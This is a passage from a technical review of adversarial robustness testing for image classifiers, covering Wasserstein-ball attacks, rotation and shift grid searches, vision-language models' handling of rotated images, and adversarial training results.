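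For example, suppose a white pixel with mass 1 has a single black neighbour one pixel away, and the transport cost can be at most 0.5. The white pixel's row in the transport plan starts as (1, 0), meaning all the mass stays in place, and a gradient step changes it to (0.6, 1.2). The table shows the steps of the bisection.

| Price | Nearest valid row | Cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | Raise the price |
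| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.3 | Lower it |
| 0.5 | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.55 | Raise it |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.425 | Lower it |
| 0.6 (limit) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | Stop |

Each try halves the remaining range, and in the experiments 15 tries usually gave enough precision. Wu and colleagues had first used Dykstra's algorithm, an older method that projects onto the two conditions in turn, but it converged very slowly in some cases.

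Their second attack is a Frank-Wolfe search. In each round, it approximates the loss as a linear function of the transport plan, finds the plan within the budget that maximizes this approximation, and moves part of the way toward it. A mixture of two plans within the budget is also within the budget, so the search stays inside the ball without projection.

Finding the best plan for a linear loss also reduces to finding the right penalty on transport, but ties can make the plan exceed the budget. Suppose that moving one unit of mass to the next pixel raises the loss by 2, and the budget allows only half a unit to move. At the correct penalty of 2, moving and staying are equally good, so a tiny rounding error can move the whole unit, twice what the budget allows. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small entropy term, which divides the mass smoothly between the options. The term does far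 less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn. In the test with two random images, both new methods gave the correct distances of 0.500 and 0.797 to three decimal places.

The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly. All the attacks used straight-line distances and 5 by 5 local plans.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | ImageNet, ε = 0.005 |
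|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72.0 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, larger γ | 96.5 | 93.0 | 85.7 | 52.4 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smaller γ | 95.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 38.1 |
| PGD with exact projection | 63.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

Wong and colleagues chose the larger γ for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the exact attack leaves 3.4% accuracy, compared with 85.7% at Wong and colleagues' setting and 65.6% after Wu and colleagues tuned it. Wong and colleagues needed ε = 0.1 to bring the same network down to 3%, so the exact attack does about the same damage with an ε one twentieth as large.

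The ImageNet test used only the first 100 validation images, so 7% is seven images, and the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The projected Sinkhorn figures in that column are also odd, because they aren't whole percentages, as results on 100 images should be. Still, the gap between 38% and 7% is far too large for either problem to explain.

The new attacks also require less computation. On CIFAR-10, exact projection needed 15 inner iterations, compared with 33 to 79 for projected Sinkhorn, and each iteration was five to seven times faster. Frank-Wolfe iterations were two to three times faster than those of exact projection. On ImageNet, the speed per iteration depended on the hardware, and projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than exact projection on one of the two graphics cards tested.

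The projection is exact, but PGD can miss the worst image in the ball, because a neural network's loss has many local peaks and PGD can stop at one of them. The 3.4% is therefore still an upper limit on the classifier's true worst-case accuracy.

### Clipping can break the budget

None of the projections described so far prevents a pixel from becoming brighter than white. In per-pixel attacks, testers fix this by clipping, which sets every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0. Clipping is safe in an l-infinity ball because it never moves the image farther from the original. In a Wasserstein ball, clipping pixels that are too bright removes mass, which can increase the distance from the original.

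Suppose a row of 11 pixels is white at positions 1, 2, 10 and 11 and black in between. Moving 0.2 of brightness from the first pixel to the second moves 5% of the mass by one pixel, so the distance is 0.05. The second pixel now has a value of 1.2, and clipping returns it to 1. Only the left pair loses brightness, so after the tester scales the total mass back to 1, the right pair holds a larger share than before. Matching the original now requires moving mass across the gap. The distance, calculated from the running totals, is about 0.26, more than five times what it was before clipping. Brightening the clipped picture to restore its lost mass doesn't help, because it pushes the white pixels above 1 again.

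Wong and colleagues clipped their images in this way. According to Hu and colleagues, the clipped images rarely left the ball, because the original attack often used less than half its budget. When Hu and colleagues tried stronger attacks that reached the edge of the ball, clipping made the images exceed the budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

Wu and colleagues checked the output of each attack on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, using a linear programming solver to compute the exact distances. The table gives the average distance from the original, the brightest pixel in any image, and the largest share of mass above the white level.

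| Attack | Average distance | Brightest pixel | Mass above white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.11 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Exact projection, uncorrected | 0.49 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Exact projection, corrected | 0.44 | 1.00 | under 0.001% |
| Frank-Wolfe, uncorrected | 0.43 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, corrected | 0.40 | 1.00 | under 0.001% |

Projected Sinkhorn used barely a fifth of its budget. Exact projection used nearly all of it, but only by making some pixels four times brighter than white. The corrected attacks end with one more projection, which limits how much mass each pixel can receive. This weakens them, sometimes considerably. With the correction, accuracy under the exact attack rises from 42.6% to 63.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 0% to 7% on the ImageNet sample. The accuracy table above gives corrected figures for the two new attacks but not for projected Sinkhorn,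 which Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct. Projected Sinkhorn is therefore probably even weaker than it looks in the table.

### Constrained Sinkhorn and larger steps

Hu and colleagues apply the limit in every round instead of at the end. Their constrained Sinkhorn method adds a ceiling to the entropy-regularised problem so that no pixel of z can exceed the white level. When the image is scaled to a total mass of 1, that level is 1 divided by the image's original total brightness. The method enforces the ceiling with one extra number per pixel, which stays at zero for most pixels and reduces those that would otherwise become too bright. The projection stops only when the plan's transport cost is at most 1% over budget and the total mass is within 1% of the correct value.

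The extra condition increased the running time on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Hu and colleagues cut this to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the final numbers of the previous one. On its own, the ceiling slightly weakened the attack, raising the average budget needed to fool an ordinary MNIST classifier from 0.443 to 0.460.

The large gains came from two changes to the uphill step. Wong and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient, so they change every pixel by the same amount before projecting. Hu and colleagues change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which concentrates the step on the pixels that most affect the loss. They also take much larger steps, which can add up to 6% of the image's total mass to a single pixel. With both changes, the average budget needed on MNIST fell to 0.135.

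The CIFAR-10 classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein changes kept 82% accuracy under the original attack at a budget of 100, measured in units of ε times the number of pixels. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 55%, and the new gradient direction reduced it to 20%. At a budget of 500, accuracy fell from 80% under the original attack to 1%. The classifier had looked almost unaffected by the size of the budget because the original attack was too weak to make use of a larger one.

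These budgets don't convert directly into those of Wu and colleagues, who treat colour channels differently. Both papers report that the original search needs large steps to make progress, as expected if the entropy term keeps pulling the image back. Steps above 0.08 caused numerical problems in the constrained method, so its users can't keep increasing the step size.

### A cheaper search, and work from 2025 and 2026

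*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) runs PGD on the flows between neighbouring pixels of greyscale images, which Levine and Feizi had introduced. A 28 by 28 digit has 1,512 such flows. The new image is the original plus a fixed linear function of the flows, so the tester can add that function to the front of the classifier as an extra layer. The Wasserstein limit becomes a limit on the sum of the absolute flows, and fast methods for projecting onto that constraint already exist. The total mass can't change, since whatever leaves one pixel arrives at another, but pixels can still become negative. Wegel and colleagues report that the attack takes much less computation than earlier ones.

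Their budget measures distance in steps along the grid, so the search covers only part of the ball of the same radius under straight-line distance. If the search finds no image that fools the classifier, that is weaker evidence of robustness in the rest of the ball than in the part searched.

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no stronger or faster attack on the pixel mass of a single image, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Three recent papers use similar terms but address different problems, so their methods can't replace the attacks from 2020 in a test of rotated or warped pictures. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes a "Wasserstein attack" that moves probability between whole data points and can split one point's weight among several altered copies. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) shifts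 an entire dataset until a chosen statistic, such as the average of one variable, reaches a set value, and measures how a model's predictions change. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) measures the earth mover's distance between images, but it looks for an image as far from the original as possible, with no limit on the distance.

### What the damaging images look like

The images that Wong and colleagues produced seemed to support using the Wasserstein distance. The changes followed the outlines of the digit or object, while l-infinity attacks also scattered noise over the background. Wong and colleagues took this as a sign that the Wasserstein attack alters images according to their content.

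Wu and colleagues attribute the outlines to the entropy term. If every pixel spreads some of its mass evenly over its neighbours, each pixel in a flat area receives about as much as it loses, but bright pixels at an edge lose more than they get back from dark ones. Plotting the change therefore shows the edges of the picture, much as subtracting a blurred photograph from the original would.

Wu and colleagues tested this by changing only the entropy weight in their own Frank-Wolfe attack. With a weight of 0.001, the attack moved the mass of a few pixels and produced no outlines, which appeared when the weight was 10. Wong and colleagues had also seen heavy regularisation blur their images, sometimes so badly that the attack found no damaging image. The evidence favours Wu and colleagues, since they could turn the outlines on and off with a single setting. However, projected Sinkhorn produced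 clear outlines in their tests when they used small steps and many rounds. With its usual large steps, the changes were often blurry and had no clear shape, though they still spread over many more pixels than in the exact attacks.

A small ε allows only a few large moves. At ε = 0.005, a tester can move about five pixels' worth of mass by one pixel in an evenly bright 32 by 32 image. The exact attacks make these moves where they harm the classifier most, and the result looks like a few misplaced dots. Failing on such images is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle an image rotated by a few degrees.

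Hu and colleagues suggest requiring smoother movement, so that neighbouring pixels travel in similar directions, as they do in a shift or a lens distortion. They propose two ways to do this but tested neither. One is to limit how much the movements in a plan vary. This limit isn't convex, meaning that a mixture of two allowed plans may break it, so the existing projections don't work. The other is to blur the gradient before each step.

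### Movements that a 5 by 5 plan leaves out

A 5 by 5 local plan can move mass, and therefore the centre of mass, by at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically, so it can't produce a larger shift, as Hu and colleagues point out. Two pixels is less than 1% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, while the spatial tests by Engstrom and colleagues allow shifts of 24 pixels. The plan also can't enlarge a uniformly bright 224-pixel picture by 10%, because that would move the mass outward by 8.6 pixels on average, and the longest move the plan allows, along the diagonal, is 2.83 pixels.

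At the budgets in common use, this restriction probably weakens the attack very little. An attacker with ε = 0.1 couldn't shift the whole picture by two pixels anyway. Wong and colleagues compared several plan sizes on MNIST and found similar results for all except the smallest. With 3 by 3 plans, the attack left one robust classifier at 41% accuracy however large the budget became, while attacks with larger plans succeeded against it.

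The restriction can make results at large budgets misleading. Every 5 by 5 plan has a transport cost of at most 2.83 per unit of mass, so a search with ε = 5 explores the same images as one with ε = 2.83. The tester may believe that the classifier withstood four-pixel shifts, which the search never tried. A tester who reports a large budget should also report the size of the local plan, and test shifts separately.

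### Checks before reporting a result

A tester can catch most of these errors by examining the altered images rather than relying on the attack's own figures. The first check is to recompute each image's exact distance from the original with a linear programming solver, using the full transport plan where memory allows. An image whose distance exceeds ε doesn't count. An average distance far below ε, such as the 0.11 that projected Sinkhorn reached when ε was 0.5, suggests that the search is too weak, although an attack may also stop early because it has already succeeded.

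After saving and reopening the image, the tester should also compare the total mass of each channel with the original and confirm that every pixel is between 0 and 1. Saving can change the result because an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per channel. If an attack has made tiny changes all over the picture, rounding alone can move roughly 0.1% of the mass by about a pixel, which is as large as the smallest budget in the CIFAR-10 tests.

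Accuracy under attack should never rise as the budget grows, since a larger ball contains every image in a smaller one. Wu and colleagues found an exception when they ran the Frank-Wolfe attack, with its pixel-range correction, on an MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained against their own attack. Accuracy rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily to 0%, so the correction caused the rise, not the classifier. A tester can prevent such reversals by counting any image that fools the classifier at one budget as a success at every larger budget.

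A second attack would also have exposed the problem, because PGD with exact projection cut the same classifier's accuracy to 0.6% at ε = 0.5. The two attacks usually agree within a few points, so a large gap is a reason to investigate the weaker one. Both should run until more rounds stop lowering the accuracy. The tester can then combine the results, counting each image as correct only if the classifier withstood both attacks.

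## Searching over rotations, shifts and rescalings directly

A rotation and shift together have only three parameters, so a tester can try hundreds of settings on each picture and keep the most damaging one. Unlike a search inside a Wasserstein ball, this search needs no projection, and every picture it produces is within the budget.

### Four numbers that move every pixel

Take the centre of the picture as the origin. A rotation by θ degrees, a rescaling by a factor s and a shift of δu pixels sideways and δv pixels vertically move the pixel at (u, v) to

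$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=s\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{bmatrix}$$

Engstrom and colleagues use this formula with s = 1. Rotating a pixel 10 places to the side of the centre by 30 degrees and then shifting it 3 pixels sideways moves it to (11.66, 5), between two grid positions.

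Software therefore works backwards from each pixel of the new picture, solving the formula for (u, v) and reading the original brightness there. That point usually lies between four original pixels, so bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them, giving closer pixels more weight. If the point is 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down, the weights are 0.28 for the top left pixel, 0.12 for the top right, 0.42 for the bottom left and 0.18 for the bottom right.

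Some points also lie outside the original frame, where there are no pixel values. Most software fills them with black. Rotating a square picture by 5 degrees leaves 4% of the frame empty, rotating it by 10 degrees leaves 7%, and rotating it by 30 degrees leaves 15%. An equal area of the original picture moves out of the frame.

### Gradient steps, a full grid, or ten random tries

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to find the worst rotation and shift, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width.

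The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Bilinear interpolation makes this possible because it lets the tester compute how the loss responds to a small change of angle. The grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, for 775 altered copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, the grid points are 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels apart. The worst-of-k search draws ten random settings (k = 10) and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Only the gradient search needs access to the model's internals.

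The table gives the percentage of test pictures that ordinary networks still classified correctly.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Shift only, one random try | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Shift only, grid | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Rotation only, one random try | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Rotation only, grid | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Both, one random try | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
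| Both, gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Both, worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Both, grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, two hundred gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random rotation and shift did, and on ImageNet the two lowered it by about the same amount. Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered it far more. A tester who relied on gradients would have reported 63% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose true worst-case accuracy was below 3%.

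At these ranges, rotation harmed every network more than shifting did, and combining the two did more harm than either alone, most clearly on MNIST. There, the network misclassified about 29% of the digits under the rotation grid and about 10% under the shift grid, so it classified at least 61% correctly under both. It classified only 26% correctly throughout the combined grid. Testing rotations and shifts separately would therefore have missed failures on at least a third of the digits.

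The networks in the table date from 2017, and the figures are of little use for judging current models. The comparison between search methods has held up better. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ran the same 775-point grid on a different CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 92.1% to 9.5%. For one of the networks they had trained to resist rotation, accuracy was 89.9% under a gradient search and 69.7% under the grid.

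Yang and colleagues then checked whether a grid of 775 points was enough. A finer grid of 7,500 points lowered the accuracy of three such CIFAR-10 networks by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The standard grid therefore comes close to the worst case for those networks but slightly overstates their robustness.

### Why the gradient leads nowhere

Gradient methods work well for per-pixel changes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the loss has many peaks for these changes too, but searches from different starting points reach peaks of similar height, so it matters little which peak a search finds.

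Plots of the loss against the rotation angle and the sideways shift showed many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient gives only the slope at the current angle, so a search that follows it stops at the top of the nearest peak. On MNIST the plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope is close to zero and the search barely moves.

The number of parameters probably explains much of the difference. A per-pixel search on CIFAR-10 can adjust 3,072 values, so when changing one no longer helps, changing another usually does. A spatial search can adjust only three parameters, and a small change to any of them alters nearly every pixel.

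The angles that fool a classifier fall in separate ranges. A network may mislabel a photograph rotated by 8 degrees, label it correctly at 12 and mislabel it again at 20. Testing only the largest allowed angle would miss many of these failures.

Random tries avoid the problem because they don't follow the slope. If a share p of all settings fools the classifier on a given picture, k independent tries find at least one of them with probability

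$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Ten tries succeed 89% of the time when p = 20%, but only 10% of the time when p = 1%, or about eight points of the grid. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures had only a few damaging settings, but a significant fraction had 20% or more. This is why ten tries are much better than one but still much less effective than searching the whole grid.

A tester can also add per-pixel changes to the rotated picture. In the same study, the damage from the two kinds of change roughly added up, so a network that passes each test separately may fail when an attacker uses both.

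### Separating rotation from blur and borders

Rotating a test picture also blurs it through interpolation, leaves black corners in the frame and cuts off some of the content. A classifier that gets the rotated picture wrong might have classified it correctly if only the angle had changed.

Interpolation can erase fine detail that a shift was only meant to move. If a picture consists of alternating white and black columns one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by half a pixel averages each column with its neighbour and leaves uniform grey.

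Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of lost content by padding each picture with black before moving it, so that nothing left the frame, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.6%, compared with 2.8% without padding. On ImageNet it was 15.4%, compared with 31.4%. Lost content therefore can't be the main reason for the drop in accuracy, though it may explain a good part of the errors from shifts on CIFAR-10, where padding raised worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 66% to 83%.

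Padding still leaves a tilted edge between picture and background. Another control fills the corners with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a worst-case accuracy of 5.4% with mirrored borders and 8.1% with black ones. The main results give 2.8% for what should be the same black-border test, so a gap of a few points means little here. The borders had a much clearer effect on networks trained with rotated pictures. One trained with black corners had 60% accuracy when tested with black corners, but only 41% with mirrored ones. Testers should report the fill with any robustness figure and try at least one fill that the developer didn't use in training.

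Cropping removes the borders. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated photographs one degree at a time and kept only the central region. The largest upright square that fits inside a rotated square has a side of 1/(sin θ + cos θ) times the original. At 30 degrees, this is 73% of the width and just over half the area. For a fair comparison, testers need to crop the unrotated picture the same way, or they will also measure the effect of cropping.

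The rotate-and-return test checks for the effects of blur and lost content together. The tester rotates the picture by θ and then back by −θ with the same software, which leaves it upright but interpolated twice and missing its corners. If the classifier labels this picture correctly, blur and lost corners probably didn't cause its error on the rotated picture. An incorrect label is harder to interpret, because the second interpolation adds damage that the rotated picture didn't have.

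An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how large that added damage can be. They trained one network to estimate how a CIFAR-10 picture had been rotated and shifted, and a second to classify the picture after software had undone the estimated change. When the software transformed the rotated picture again, worst-case accuracy was 45%. They then subtracted the estimate from the original angle and shift, and applied only the remainder to the untouched picture. Accuracy rose to 83%, although the object was in the same position. The 38-point gap therefore comes from the second round of interpolation and borders. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so larger photographs would probably lose less accuracy.

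Rotating an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees is the cleanest test because it needs no interpolation and, if the image is square, leaves no empty corners. But it doesn't test the small angles found in slightly tilted photographs.

### Rescaling and the resampling filter

Engstrom and colleagues didn't search over scale. Adding five scale factors to their grid would increase the number of copies per picture from 775 to 3,875, which is still practical for a model that runs on the tester's own hardware.

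The tester first has to decide what rescaling means. In the formula above, s = 0.9 shrinks the object inside a frame of fixed size and leaves an empty border covering 19% of the frame. If the tester shrinks the image file instead, most classifiers resize it to a fixed width, so the object returns to its old size and the main lasting change is lost detail.

The resampling filter, the rule that turns many old pixels into fewer new ones, affects both versions. When a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel covers 16 old ones. Plain bilinear interpolation uses only four of them, while an area-averaging filter uses all 16. If the earlier pattern of alternating white and black columns is halved in width, keeping every second column gives a picture that is all white or all black, while averaging gives grey. Two programs can therefore produce different pictures from the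 same scale factor, and an error under one filter may disappear under another. A tester should name the filter and repeat the test with a second one.

Most measured results for classifiers are averages. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two ImageNet classifiers on a fixed set of altered images. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 80.3% to 75.8% under rescaling and to 67.7% under rotation. ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, fell from 83.8% to 78.9% and 75.4%, respectively. Each figure depends on the range chosen for that edit, so the comparison doesn't prove that rotation is harder in general. The manuscript still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to insert a metric's name once someone has verified it, which is a reason to treat its numbers with caution.

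In the earlier study by Kirupakaran, more accurate classifiers tolerated smaller pictures. Familiarity with the content also seems to matter. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a full-size character next to one shrunk to between 0.1 and 0.9 of its size, and asked whether the two were the same. GPT-5.2 was right on 98.8% of pairs in Times New Roman but on only 79.7% of pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. It was right on 98.8% of the handwritten pairs when both characters were full-size, so the size difference seems to cause most of the errors. But thin pen strokes may vanish at a tenth of full size, and the average over all the sizes doesn't separate that loss from a failure to match the shapes.

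### Smooth displacement fields

A displacement field gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical movement, and the tester requires neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways. The field can describe a picture that bends like a page in a book, which a few parameters can't, and the requirement on neighbours prevents the isolated jumps that a free transport plan allows. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the field has 2,048 adjustable numbers, compared with three for a rotation and shift and about a million for a transport plan over one colour channel.

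Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced an attack of this kind in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the method moves individual pixels, keeps the movement smooth across the whole image, and adjusts the movement to make a wrong label more likely. The search needs gradients from the model or a substitute, because 2,048 numbers are too many to search with a grid.

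One simple measure of roughness is the largest difference between the movements of two adjacent pixels. A shift moves every pixel equally, so its roughness is zero. A rotation by θ has a roughness of 2 sin(θ/2), which is 0.17 pixels at 10 degrees, and a rescaling by s has one of |s − 1|. Limiting roughness to 0.2 pixels therefore allows rotations of up to about 11 degrees, enlargements of up to 20% and shifts of any length. The tester also needs to limit how far pixels may move, because a long shift could take the object out of the frame.

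A displacement field can also enlarge a white digit, which the Wasserstein ball excludes because it requires images to have equal mass. Hu and colleagues proposed smoother transport plans but didn't test them. Such plans would make the two threat models more similar, but not equal.

### Vision transformers and CLIP-type encoders

Many current image models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. A positional encoding records where each patch came from. Some convolutional networks guarantee by design that their internal features rotate with the picture. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) notes that this guarantee is hard to enforce in a transformer because the positional encoding breaks the symmetry.

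Positional encoding seems to be only part of the problem. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, on segmentation, which means assigning a class to each part of a picture. The score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. It fell from 0.76 on upright pictures to 0.46 after a 90-degree rotation, even though the experimenters turned the model's features back before scoring them. A wrap-around shift left the score at 0.76. A version of the model without positional encoding also fell under rotation, from 0.76 to 0.44, so something else must account for most of the loss. One likely cause is that rotation also turns the content of each patch, and the networks had trained mainly on upright pictures.

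Qiu and colleagues measured how much the features change at smaller angles by comparing upright and rotated characters in DINOv2 and in CLIP and SigLIP, two encoders trained to match pictures with captions. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then became less similar, fastest in DINOv2. Similar features make a stable label more likely but don't guarantee it, since a picture near the boundary between two classes can change label after a small change in its features.

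None of these 2026 studies searched for the worst angle for each picture. They show that rotation still affects current models, but not whether the gap between average and worst-case accuracy is as wide as it was for the 2017 networks or much narrower.

### Naming the object and naming the angle

A tester can measure whether a vision-language model still recognises a rotated object and whether it can tell that the picture is rotated. The two abilities need separate tests, because a model can be good at either one and poor at the other.

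Models seem to recognize rotated objects well, but the evidence is weak. Qiu and colleagues rotated images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked six models to choose the main object from seven options. All six scored 100% on photographs and between 94.5% and 97.5% on sketches. But the prompt also contained the upright original, so a model could answer from that without using the rotated copy.

Detecting the rotation was harder for most models. When asked whether rotating the first photograph could produce the second, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing, because it almost always answered "No". When the images were printed letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 accepted only 53% of the true matches.

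Part of this failure comes from the prompt. With two labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of the true matches among Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and still rejected 91% of the false ones. The same examples didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models a single photograph at a time and asked them to choose from four options how far it had been turned counter-clockwise. The table gives the share of correct answers on 50 photographs.

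| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The models recognised upright pictures almost perfectly, and the larger ones usually recognised upside-down pictures too. They mainly struggled to tell a quarter turn to the left from one to the right. The selection of photographs exaggerates the gap between models and people. Niu and colleagues discarded any picture that two or more of their three human evaluators got wrong, which raised the human score. They also filled this set with pictures that had seemed hard to judge at first sight.

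GPT-4o judged a photograph's rotation more accurately when the experimenters asked it about four copies. They turned the photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked about each copy separately, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. Accuracy on photographs originally rotated by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The method takes four calls per picture and only works when the possible angles form a short known list.

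The difficulty seems to arise after the image encoder. Gopinath and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the angle from the encoder features of four open models, with an average error below 3 degrees. However, they fitted a separate formula for each scene and tested it on other angles of the same scene. The features clearly contain the angle, but a language model would need a rule that works for new pictures.

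Asking a model how it would handle a rotated picture cannot replace testing it on one. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether three Qwen models could state what text they would read if an image were turned upside down. All three scored below 3% accuracy with each of five wordings of the question.

The models in these tests date mostly from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A tester can run the same searches on newer models through an ordinary paid interface, but cost limits which search is practical. For 1,000 pictures, the 775-point grid takes 775,000 calls and worst-of-10 takes 10,000. A practical plan is to run worst-of-10 on the full set and the grid on a random sample of about 50 pictures. The grid adds 38,750 calls and shows how many failures worst-of-10 missed in that sample.

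## Training and certifying classifiers against these changes

A developer can train a classifier on altered images that a search finds it mislabels. This often makes the classifier more robust, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to images the search missed. A certificate proves that no change up to a given size alters the label, though researchers have certified only tiny changes when the change involves moving pixel mass. The main practical question for both methods is whether protection within a Wasserstein ball extends to real rotations.

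### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal B(x_i,\epsilon)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)$$

For each training picture, the developer runs an attack on the current network, computes the loss ℓ on the resulting image, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The attack has to run again each time the picture is used, because the network with its new weights is vulnerable to different changes.

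Repeating the attack takes a lot of computation, so developers often train with a weaker attack than they test with. Wong and colleagues used 50 rounds of PGD in training and up to 400 in the CIFAR-10 test. They also increased ε gradually and trained on the first image that fooled the network. Accuracy under their attack at ε = 0.1 rose from 3% to 76%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.7% to 80.7%.

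The formula is defined by the worst image in the ball, but an attack may not find that image. If the attack is weak, the network may become robust to little beyond the images that attack produces.

### How the 76% fared under stronger attacks

In 2020, Wu and colleagues used new attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell from the earlier 76% to 41.2%, even though ε was only 0.005, one twentieth of the original budget. They then trained a new network with their own Frank-Wolfe attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. The two new attacks kept pixel values in range.

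| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Trained with projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 72.4 | 55.5 | 41.2 |
| Trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 56.8 |

The older training still helped on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 41.2% with it and 3.4% without it. On MNIST it did harm. Under the exact attack at ε = 0.1, the network trained the older way had 1.1% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the attack used in its training. Their own MNIST network kept 59.7% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.6% for the older one. They trained it at ε = 0.3 because training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5.

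The comparison on CIFAR-10 probably makes the newer attack look slightly better than it is. Wu and colleagues trained their network at exactly the budget in the last column, while the older network was trained at budgets from 0.01 to 0.38. Their network also did better against Frank-Wolfe, the attack it was trained on, than against PGD with exact projection (62.6% versus 56.8%), so it may have overfitted slightly to Frank-Wolfe.

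Hu and colleagues trained networks with their constrained Sinkhorn attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 52% accuracy at a budget of 100, in units of ε times the number of pixels, and 43% at budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Raising the budget from 200 to 1,600 allows many more images, so the constant accuracy suggests that the attack can't use the larger budget. The accuracy of Wong and colleagues' network had also levelled off, until a stronger attack broke the network. Hu and colleagues got almost the same results when they changed the attack's step size, but that rules out only a poor choice of step size, not other weaknesses in the attack.

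### Wasserstein training and real rotations

Hu and colleagues also tested whether their trained networks handle ordinary edits better. They applied each edit at a fixed strength to every test image, without searching for the worst case. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Change | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
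| None | 94.8 | 84.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Rotate by 5 degrees | 91.6 | 82.8 | 98.5 | 91.0 |
| Rotate by 10 degrees | 86.6 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 88.7 |
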